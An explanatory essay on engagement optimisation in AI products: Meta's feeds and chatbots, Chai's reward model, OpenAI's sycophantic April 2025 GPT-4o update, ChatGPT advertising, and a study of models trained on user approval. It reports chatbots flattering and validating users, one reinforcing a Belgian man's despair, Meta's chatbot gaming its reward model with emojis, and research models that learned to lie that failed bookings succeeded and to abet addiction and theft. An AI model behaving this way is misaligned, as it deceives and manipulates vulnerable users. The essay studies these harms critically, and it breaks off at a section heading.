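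The evidence suggests that Meta is still raising engagement in an already heavily optimised product, and that language models contribute to some of the gains. The gains known to come from a change in model architecture are around 1%. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rest comes from language models, larger conventional models or having more videos to show.

### People's goals and Meta's measures

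Zuckerberg has described a more ambitious goal for these models than increasing viewing time. In January 2026 he told investors that Meta would soon understand each person's goals and show them content that "helps them improve their lives in the ways that they want". In April he said the apps had so far relied on statistical patterns in who engages with what, but the new models would understand what a person cares about and what each post is about, and so could show people more useful things.

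An older feed that uses only clicks and watch time can't easily distinguish a person who wants to learn Spanish from one who keeps watching clips of language mistakes. With a language model, the feed could use the person's answers to questions about their interests, or other things they write. Instagram already has a page called "Your Algo" where people can describe what they want to see in their own words, and Facebook has a similar feature called "Shape Your Feed".

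But a system can identify a user's goal without helping him reach it. Suppose it correctly infers that a man wants to get fit. It could show him a ten-minute workout, after which he puts down the phone and exercises, or an hour of other people's workouts. Both fit his interests, but a model that scores posts by expected watch time will rank the hour higher. To rank the ten-minute workout higher, the system would need a different score, such as one based on whether he later says that the feed helped him.

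The measures Meta reports to investors are time, views, sessions and retention. On the same call in April, Zuckerberg said Meta was seeing an "increasing return on the amount that we can improve engagement", and gave this as a reason to keep investing. Li begins her account of the business each quarter with two drivers of revenue: providing engaging experiences and making money from that engagement. Even for "Shape Your Feed", a tool meant to give people control, the result Meta reported was retention of over 80% among those who engage with it.

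In July Li called reshares and time spent "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". That inference is doubtful under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which time spent also rises when a feed is merely harder to stop watching. Reshares are doubtful evidence too, since many of the people Facebook surveyed for its 2018 change put a low value on having their posts reshared. Sessions are slightly better evidence than watch time, because in the model the reflective part of a person decides whether to open the app. By that standard the 0.15% is more encouraging than the 10%, though much smaller.

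In Meta's defence, companies use earnings calls to explain their revenue, so investors would expect it to mention engagement whatever its other aims were. Meta may well also survey people about what they get out of its apps. Still, the claim about people's goals could be tested. Meta could ask a random group of users what they want from Instagram, give half of them a feed built around their answers, and publish how satisfied they were months later and how much time they spent. The result would be most informative if satisfaction rose and time fell, because Meta would then have to choose between the two.

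Meta applies similar measures to its chatbot. It told investors in January that personalised replies from Meta AI led to more engagement in early tests. After it moved the assistant to a stronger model in April, sessions per user rose by a double-digit percentage, and by October average time per user had doubled, according to 东方财富网. People may simply be getting more help from a better assistant, but counts of sessions or minutes can't show whether they are. These counts are harder to interpret for an assistant than for a feed, since a good answer can end a conversation early.

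### Feeds of AI-generated video

Ranking can only choose from what exists. In autumn 2025 Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed in which AI generated the videos.

Meta's version, Vibes, opened in September 2025 inside the Meta AI app. People could scroll through short AI-generated clips, make their own from a written description, or alter someone else's and share the result on Instagram or Facebook. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* reports that, a month later, Meta said retention looked good, use was growing every week, and the creation of images and videos in the app had risen more than tenfold since the launch. The tenfold rise is less impressive than it sounds, because Meta had just added a feature meant to get people to create things. None of the three claims includes the number of viewers or how long they watched.

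OpenAI launched its Sora app five days after Vibes, at first by invitation in the US and Canada. Its main attraction was letting people put themselves and consenting friends into realistic generated scenes. OpenAI said it was not optimising the feed for time spent. It said the app would by default favour people the user knew and videos likely to inspire the user to make something, and would periodically ask users how it was affecting them. These commitments were unusual for a video feed, but the app used the endless vertical scroll that TikTok had made familiar.

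Sora passed a million downloads in under five days, but the analytics firm Appfigures estimated that downloads in January 2026 were 45% lower than in December. In March OpenAI announced that it was closing the app.

Sora's closure is weak evidence that people don't want generated video. Generating a video takes far more computing power than recommending one that already exists, so an app like Sora has to earn more from each viewer to survive. OpenAI also had other uses for its computers. The closure doesn't show that a feed must maximise time spent to succeed either, since there was no version of Sora that did so for comparison. The episode does suggest that novelty can lead many people to download an app without making them regular users.

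Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app early in 2026. In his opening remarks to investors that July, Zuckerberg didn't mention Vibes but talked about bringing AI-generated material into the company's main services. He said people there can already see posts from friends and from creators they don't follow, and that Meta's new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content".

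That plan avoids Sora's hardest problem, which was getting people to open a new app every day. Meta can put a generated clip between two human-made ones, see whether people keep watching, and adjust the mix for each person. A month of disappointing results would do Meta little harm.

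## Chai's chatbot selected to keep people talking

In 2023 a small company, Chai Research, showed that the method behind ranked feeds also works on conversation. Chai's companion app offers chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters. Its system drafted several replies to each message, predicted which one would keep the user talking, and sent that one. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the system and its A/B tests, and states that a social chatbot's most important property is how engaging and entertaining it is.

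Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, came to this market partly by accident. In *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI*, a January 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, he recalls that nobody used the news and recipe chatbots he built. Then his sister, who was learning to program, made a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users, who had spent an average of 20 minutes on it.

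### Labels from ordinary use

Chai started with GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. The usual next step would have been to pay people to compare replies. That is slow and expensive, and Irvine and colleagues also thought paid annotators would find it hard to judge how engaging a reply was. So they took their labels from what Chai's users did, in three ways:

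- **Continuation:** a reply counts as good if the user sent at least K more messages after it.
- **Retry:** a reply counts as bad if the user pressed the button for a different one.
- **Stars:** a reply counts as good if the user gave it at least a set number of stars out of four. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies.

In a conversation with N replies, the continuation rule gives reply number i this label:

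y = 1 if N − i ≥ K, and y = 0 otherwise

With K = 2 and ten replies, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0, whether the user stopped because she was bored or because her bus arrived. Much of the noise from interruptions like the bus averages out over millions of conversations. But a reply that makes it easy to stop, such as wishing someone good night, will often be among the last two, and that effect doesn't average out.

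Chai used these labels to train a reward model to estimate the probability that a new reply would earn a 1. In most tests, the model was a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters. Chai trained it on up to 24 million rows, each containing a single reply and the conversation leading up to it.

### Choosing among four drafts

For each message the chatbot writes N different drafts, normally four (this N is separate from the N in the labelling rule). The app sends the one with the highest score:

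reply sent = argmax R(r), over the drafts r₁, …, r_N

Here R(r) is the reward model's estimate for draft r, given the conversation so far. Suppose a user writes late one evening that her presentation at work went badly. The drafts and numbers below are invented, and the last column treats the two events as independent:

| Draft | Chance of two more messages | Chance of no retry | Chance of both |
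|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds rough. Get some sleep, it'll look better tomorrow." | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| "Presentations make everyone nervous." | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| "Oh no, what went wrong? Did your boss say anything?" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| "I've missed you all day. Tell me everything." | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

A reward model trained on continuation selects the last draft, one trained on retries selects the first, and one trained on both selects the question about her boss. The advice to sleep is the most likely to end the conversation, even though it may well be the best thing she could hear.

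Selection can greatly change how often users see a certain kind of reply, though it can't make the chatbot write anything new. If 20% of drafts end with a question and those drafts always score highest, then choosing from four drafts means that 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of sent replies end with a question. With sixteen drafts, 97% do. Chai may have seen something like this. *Blurring Reality*, an MLST podcast episode that Chai sponsored, discusses how AI trained for engagement starts to end every message with a question.

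### How much longer people talked

To test a reward model, Chai randomly assigned users to the plain chatbot or to the same chatbot with the reward model, and compared the average length of their conversations over at least twelve hours. If the reward model beat the previous best, Chai ran a longer test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and counted how many came back over the next 30 days.

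With 12 million rows of data, the continuation label made conversations 51% longer and the retry label 21% longer. Star ratings made them at most 10% longer. The ratings contained little information, since 84% of them were the full four stars.

A 30-day test compared smaller gains from three reward models:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
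| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Given the margins of error, the gap between 12% and 25% is probably real, but the gap between 25% and 30% could be chance. The result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people extend a session on impulse but decide on reflection whether to come back. People may return because they were satisfied with the replies they got, and those aren't necessarily the replies they find hardest to leave unanswered.

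The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, "which translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%, but in the test that produced the 30%, conversations were only 17% longer. The 70% doesn't appear in the detailed results. It may combine two of them: a 51% gain from generating four drafts and a further 14% from generating sixteen would compound to a little over 70%. The retention increase is relative, so if 10% of users would have come back on day 30 anyway, a 30% increase would bring that to 13%.

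More data made the reward model better at its job. Irvine and colleagues fitted this line to tests with between 62,000 and 24 million rows:

gain in conversation length (%) = 11.4 × log₁₀(rows) − 50.3

The logarithm is to base 10, so each tenfold increase in data adds 11.4 percentage points. At 24 million rows the line gives 34%, well below the roughly 50% Chai observed. Most of the difference is a 14-point jump at 8 million rows, when Chai also began including more of the conversation in the reward model's input. That change accounts for 14 of the roughly 44 points gained between the smallest and largest datasets, and data accounts for the other 30 or so. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points, so the company with the most conversations to learn from has an advantage.

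These gains are far larger than the 1% or so that Meta and Kuaishou got from new recommender architectures. But Chai started with a small chatbot that nobody had yet tuned for engagement, whereas engineers had been tuning the Meta and Kuaishou feeds for years. The paper is also rough, with the placeholder "X%" in place of one result.

### What the tests left out

Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer because they enjoy it. They did not ask users whether they felt better or lonelier, slept less, saw fewer friends, or thought the time was well spent. The star ratings come closest to recording users' opinions, but each rating covers a single reply.

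The averages also exclude the heaviest use. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,000 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few such long conversations can distort an average, so the researchers counted only those of up to 100 messages. That is statistically sensible, but the reported lengths don't cover the roughly 6,000 conversations that day with more than 500 messages, where harm from overuse was most likely.

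The paper also does not describe how the selected replies differed from the rejected ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests what a continuation label might capture. It covers chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did otherwise. Conversations were also longer when the chatbot made false claims about its own sentience. These are only correlations, since people who are already absorbed may invite such messages. But a reward model learns from correlations, so it would score romantic replies highly whether or not they caused the longer conversations.

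Beauchamp thinks the product is good for people. He told Latent Space that scrolling leaves him feeling lazy, whereas people who chat with an AI feel they are taking part and have no "sense of remorse". He also said that users with depression or eating disorders say the product helps them. Some of those users are probably right. But a lack of remorse could mean either that the time was worth it or that people no longer get the feeling that used to make them stop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey with 439 people at follow-up, found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. The survey can't rule out that people whose lives were getting worse turned to chatbots more.

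### The death of a Belgian user

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversation with a Chai chatbot called Eliza. The man, whom the paper called Pierre, was a health researcher with two young children. La Libre drew on his widow's account and the chat logs, and reported that Eliza almost never contradicted him. It told him that his wife and children were dead and that he loved Eliza more than his wife. When he talked of sacrificing himself so that AI could save the planet, it did not try to dissuade him. Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called the case "a grave precedent" (Belga News Agency, *We will live as one in heaven*).

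His widow is convinced that he would be alive without the chatbot, and La Libre reports that a psychiatrist he saw from time to time agreed. The logs show the chatbot reinforcing his despair. However, he had become obsessively anxious about the climate about two years earlier. A year before his death, before he had used Chai, his wife pushed him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep or treat him. Nobody can know what he would have done without the app, and the press accounts cite no medical or legal finding on the cause.

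It is even less clear whether selecting replies for engagement played a part. Chai's timeline dates the release of its four-draft reward model to March 2023, and by the end of that month Pierre had been dead for some weeks. Most of his conversations probably came before the release, though he could have been in one of the tests. A model trained on novels might also drift into a doomed love story without any reward model. Still, Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan, who co-wrote the paper with Beauchamp, did not blame the underlying GPT-J model. He told Vice (*He Would Still Be Here*, 2023) that the optimisation towards being "more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

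Chai added a message that appears when a conversation turns to suicide. Vice tested the app after the change and could still get dangerous information by asking for it. Whatever caused Pierre's death, Chai could not have detected a problem from its engagement metrics, because a man who is still talking to a chatbot after six weeks counts as a retained user.

### Training from user behaviour since 2023

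Chai soon moved from selecting replies to changing the model that writes them. In May 2023 it used reinforcement learning to "decrease the probability a chat session ends", according to its timeline, and a month later it trained a larger reward model on 100 million signals. The fitted line predicts a gain about 7 points higher with that much data than with 24 million rows. Chai credits later training methods with raising engagement by 20% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. It says much larger models raised both screen time and revenue by 25% in December 2025.

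It also began mixing several models within one conversation, so a user might get one reply from a clever model and the next from a funny one. Chai's paper on this, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), concedes that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". The paper adds another measure, the average time each visitor spends.

Chai also sped up its testing. By early 2025 it was putting 20 to 50 models a day in front of users and ranking them by ratings within about three hours, because waiting 30 days to measure retention was, Beauchamp said, "too slow". Ratings at least record users' opinions, but three hours is too short to see whether a model is good for someone over a month. Chai's own 30-day test had also shown that an early gain in conversation length poorly predicted retention.

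Meta has published the most detailed account from a larger company. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long tests, Meta compared each of the eight versions released after the public launch with the one before it, and seven raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (roughly how many people chat and on how many days) and 19.4% in depth (how much those people chat).

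Meta tried Chai's approach and partly rejected it. One of its models predicted whether the user would send another message within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's continuation label. Nie and colleagues concluded that a chatbot could too easily game predictors of user responses under reinforcement learning, partly because users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. They used two of these predictors only to help choose training examples. The main reward came from paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies.

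Even that reward model could mispredict engagement. It was trained on user conversations, and it scored replies from version 12 of Meta's chatbot above the old ones 70.7% of the time, far above the usual range. In the live test, however, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well, in part by using many more emojis. Meta has since aimed to keep the rate below 65% so that the scores still predict engagement accurately. Meta also checked for safety violations and preachy replies, but its paper, like Chai's, reports no measure of users' well-being.

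### The size of the audience

Chai says its daily users grew from 800,000 in January 2024 to 2 million in 2025, while the average session lengthened from 60 to 90 minutes. Chai (2026) put its annualised revenue at $100 million in July 2026, up from $40 million about a year earlier. These figures may have peaked. The job site Simplify's *Chai Research*, a weak source, cites just over 1 million daily users in October 2026 and reports that the iPhone app disappeared from Apple's store that month.

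Chai has larger rivals. *Platforms vs Relationship-First Companion Apps*, by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that Character.AI has 20 million monthly users, who spend about 75 minutes a day on it. Many users of such apps are young. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried a companion chatbot and 52% used one regularly.

Talkie, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had 11 million monthly users when Apple removed it in November 2026, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026). Parents had told journalists that the app, which was listed for adults, sent children sexual and abusive messages. *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (IANS, 2026) adds that company documents reportedly showed average use of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart at more than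 70 minutes a day, though Apple removed Talkie because of the sexual content rather than the time people spent on it.

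## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot was excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, a general assistant, partly on what users approved of. Unlike Chai, it had not trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, but employees say it then chose between versions partly by how often people came back.

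OpenAI gave its own account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

### Choosing a version

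To make an update, OpenAI trains a model to imitate good replies written by people or by other models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals assess whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

For the April update, engineers built many candidates with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests of those on a small share of users. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return the next day, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

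OpenAI's post confirms only part of this. It says users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and that A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". It doesn't mention return rates for this update. The employees' claim is plausible because Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, and daily and weekly returns had since become an important measure. But nobody has published the size of the difference.

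HH did worse in OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and staff opened a Slack channel about it. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off and some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

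OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and a competitor, Anthropic, had built such a test in 2022. The company therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's impressions. It relied on the metrics and released the update, which it now says was "the wrong call".

### Complaints and a partial retreat

Users objected almost at once. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) reports that ChatGPT told a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Fortune reported that ChatGPT also encouraged someone who felt like both a god and a prophet.

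On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The previous version, GG, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", which may be true compared with HH. For the next few months, most people used GG or something close to it.

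### How approval can outweigh a better signal

OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A weighted sum shows how that could happen. Let w be the weight on approval, and let the main signal have the rest:

total reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × approval score

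Suppose a man asks whether he should put his savings into the cereal café. Using invented numbers, say a candid reply that advises against it gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering reply that calls the plan brilliant gets 0.5 from the main signal and 0.9 for approval.

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
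| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.66 | Candid |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.74 | Flattering |

The main signal scores the candid reply higher in every row. But once approval has more than about 43% of the weight, training pushes the model towards flattery. This can happen without anyone deciding that flattery is good. The approval signal can still be useful on other questions, because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong.

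The same sum helps explain OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually. At a weight of 0.4, the candid reply still scores slightly higher. But if engineers also improve the chatbot's memory, so that it can flatter the man by recalling his past successes, and the approval score for flattery rises from 0.9 to 0.97, the flattering reply gets 0.69 and scores higher than the candid one. The April update did include changes to memory. OpenAI says memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence that this happens generally.

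OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight it gave each signal in training, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The employees agreed with its main point, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Researchers have since run experiments on what models learn when they are trained on approval.

OpenAI had also relied on user preferences before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a method known inside the company as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily in this way barely improved on the company's tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public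 website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make a model unsafe.

One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that it produced a "wow" bump in daily users. This recollection is anonymous and includes no number, but it suggests that training on approval can raise engagement even if the reward doesn't measure time spent or return visits. The A/B test then gave engagement another way to influence which model was released. If the employees are right about HH, OpenAI generated several models and released one that people came back to, as Chai did with draft replies.

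### What the harm figures can and can't establish

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Schechner and colleagues mention a support group that had collected 250 cases, most of them involving ChatGPT.

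These cases are serious, but they don't show how common such crises are. Reporters and support groups learn of cases only when the people affected or their families come forward, so they miss some, and they can't tell how many similar crises would have happened anyway. The cases also can't be attributed to the April update, which was fully live for only a few days. In March, before HH was released to the public, Altman was already receiving strange emails from people about revelations they had had with ChatGPT. Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, also began talking to ChatGPT about suicide that month. If training made these crises more likely, the earlier versions of GPT-4o contributed at least as much as HH.

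OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though the two groups can overlap. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

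Many people develop psychosis or mania independently of chatbots, and some of them use ChatGPT, so OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 is not a count of people whom ChatGPT made psychotic. OpenAI also made the estimate after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, so it doesn't measure the April model.

The signs are also rare enough for small errors to matter. Suppose 0.05% of users have them, and a detector catches four-fifths of these people, or 0.04% of all users. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of the others, it will flag about 0.07% of all users, and over 40% of its flags will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its figures may change materially.

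Isolating the effect of HH would require comparing distress among people randomly given HH and people who kept the old version. OpenAI had such groups in its A/B test, but it was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. A small test might also have been inconclusive. With 10,000 people in each group and a normal rate of 0.07%, even a doubling would mean about 14 cases against 7, a difference that chance could easily produce.

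There is good evidence that the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, and credible evidence that some vulnerable people got worse while using sycophantic versions. It is not known how many of them would have been fine with a different model.

### New checks and a colder model

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. If it keeps that promise, a complaint like the Model Behavior team's about HH would now be enough to stop a release. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that outsiders could not verify the fixes, since OpenAI had published only summaries. In October the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

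In August OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Users see a pop-up noting that they have been chatting for a while, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". This resembles the break that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest.

GPT-5 became the default the same month. It flattered people less and pushed back more against delusions. After a further update in October, clinicians working with OpenAI compared over 1,800 replies on serious mental health topics and found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and the reductions don't describe everyday use because OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations. An outside comparison by the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists also favoured GPT-5, though the model still missed harmful patterns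 that built up over many messages. OpenAI has since added summaries that help ChatGPT track signs of self-harm or harm to others across a conversation. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so this safeguard doesn't seem to reduce engagement much.

In OpenAI's published example of a good reply to emotional reliance, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model answers that it wants to add to the good things people give, not replace them, and that the user deserves connection with others. Then it asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A therapist might well ask the same question, but ending a reply this way can also keep a conversation going. A test that scores only the content of a reply wouldn't distinguish a question meant to help the user from one meant to prolong the conversation.

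Many users disliked GPT-5 because they found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. Later that year it let people choose a personality for newer models, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Under the autonomy argument this is an improvement, because someone who selects a friendly chatbot knows what they are getting, whereas nobody had asked for HH. Choice helps less if the person is already losing touch with reality, and its value depends heavily on whether a friendly model can still disagree with the user.

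OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 0.1% of users still chose it every day. He puts this at about 100,000 people, which assumes 100 million daily users. The figure in the Times investigation is hundreds of millions, which would make the number several times higher. On either estimate, OpenAI gave up a product with a small number of very loyal users.

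### The goal of 5% more daily users

In October 2025, while these safety changes were still going out, Turley declared a "code orange". According to four employees, he told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The company had declared an earlier "code orange" that spring, over sycophancy.

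In December Altman went further and declared a "code red". According to Schechner and colleagues, he told staff in the memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave topping LM Arena as an example. User signals are the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o so agreeable. A spokeswoman said OpenAI now balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, which lets it make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable.

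The memos show that growth in daily use remained a target for the people deciding which model to release, but not that OpenAI resumed training for flattery. A company can also win users by making its product faster or more accurate, and the code red also called for better speed and reliability. OpenAI still missed its goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

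### Is "healthy engagement" different?

OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement". *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) explains that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI does track whether people return each day, week or month, reasoning that people come back to things that are useful.

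This is a reasonable position, and better than maximising time spent. Someone who gets her lab results explained in five minutes and comes back a month later with a tax question is a success by OpenAI's measure, though she would be a poor customer for a video feed. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, too, return visits are a better indicator of value than session length. OpenAI has also acted against its engagement numbers at least twice, by withdrawing HH and making GPT-5 less validating.

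However, HH seems to have done well on this measure. If people did return to it more often, they may have come back partly because they liked the praise, not only because it was useful. A person sliding into a delusion may also come back every day, and do so deliberately. Daily use is a harder target than monthly use because few people need help with something like lab results every day. OpenAI now separately tracks emotional reliance, which it defines to include attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI is right to check this, but the check limits the pursuit of daily use only if a bad result can stop a launch that would bring in more users, and there is no public case of that happening.

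### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. OpenAI began testing ads in the US on 9 February 2026. They appear to adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. In August 2026 ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October ads were available in 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers had used them, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Revenue is still small for that audience, at less than a dollar a year per weekly user. In April, OpenAI had expected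 $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside.

OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The system that picks ads reads the conversation and may draw on past chats, but it runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

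The psychologists Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, think the promise about answers misses the main risk. They expect a company that depends on ads to make many small design decisions that keep people using its product, rather than advertisers to rewrite replies, and the easiest way to keep people using a chatbot is to flatter them. Advisor Perspectives (2026) likewise describes the pledge about time spent as the hardest to keep.

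The comparison with social media is only partly right so far. In most ChatGPT ad campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases, so OpenAI earns more from a short conversation about which mattress to buy than from hours of casual chat. When ads launched, OpenAI's rules also kept them away from mental health topics, so the conversations most likely to involve emotional dependence should earn it nothing directly. OpenAI therefore has less incentive to prolong those conversations than a video feed's owner has to keep people watching.

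Every extra message from a free ChatGPT user costs OpenAI money, but ads also make it a chance to earn some. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day about everything will sooner or later mention something they want to buy, which gives OpenAI an opening to show a relevant ad. OpenAI can fully keep its promise about time spent and still have a new reason to want people to come back the next day.

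## What models learn when rewarded for users' approval

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so that episode doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding approval. Researchers have studied this effect more directly by training smaller models on simulated approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Within a few rounds of training on simulated users' ratings, the model learned to encourage addictions and lie about failed bookings.

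### Training on simulated ratings

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model talked to a fresh batch of simulated users, each with their own situation.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest were not used.
4. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated model then went into the next round.

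The researchers repeated this until ratings stopped rising. They used a training method that needs only separate good and bad examples, because companies get these free from their users.

Researchers tested this in four settings. In the first, simulated users told the chatbot about a problem such as gambling or violence and wanted permission to carry on, and the chatbot learned to give it. One user, a pharmacist, asked whether she could take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

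In the second setting, users were undecided about something risky, such as smoking for the first time. The simulation was set up so that those who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In the third, users asked political questions that hinted at their own views, and the model came to agree strongly with even the most extreme of those views.

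The fourth setting was booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that, and they gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, or to keep asking for details as if the booking could still go ahead.

Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

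### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

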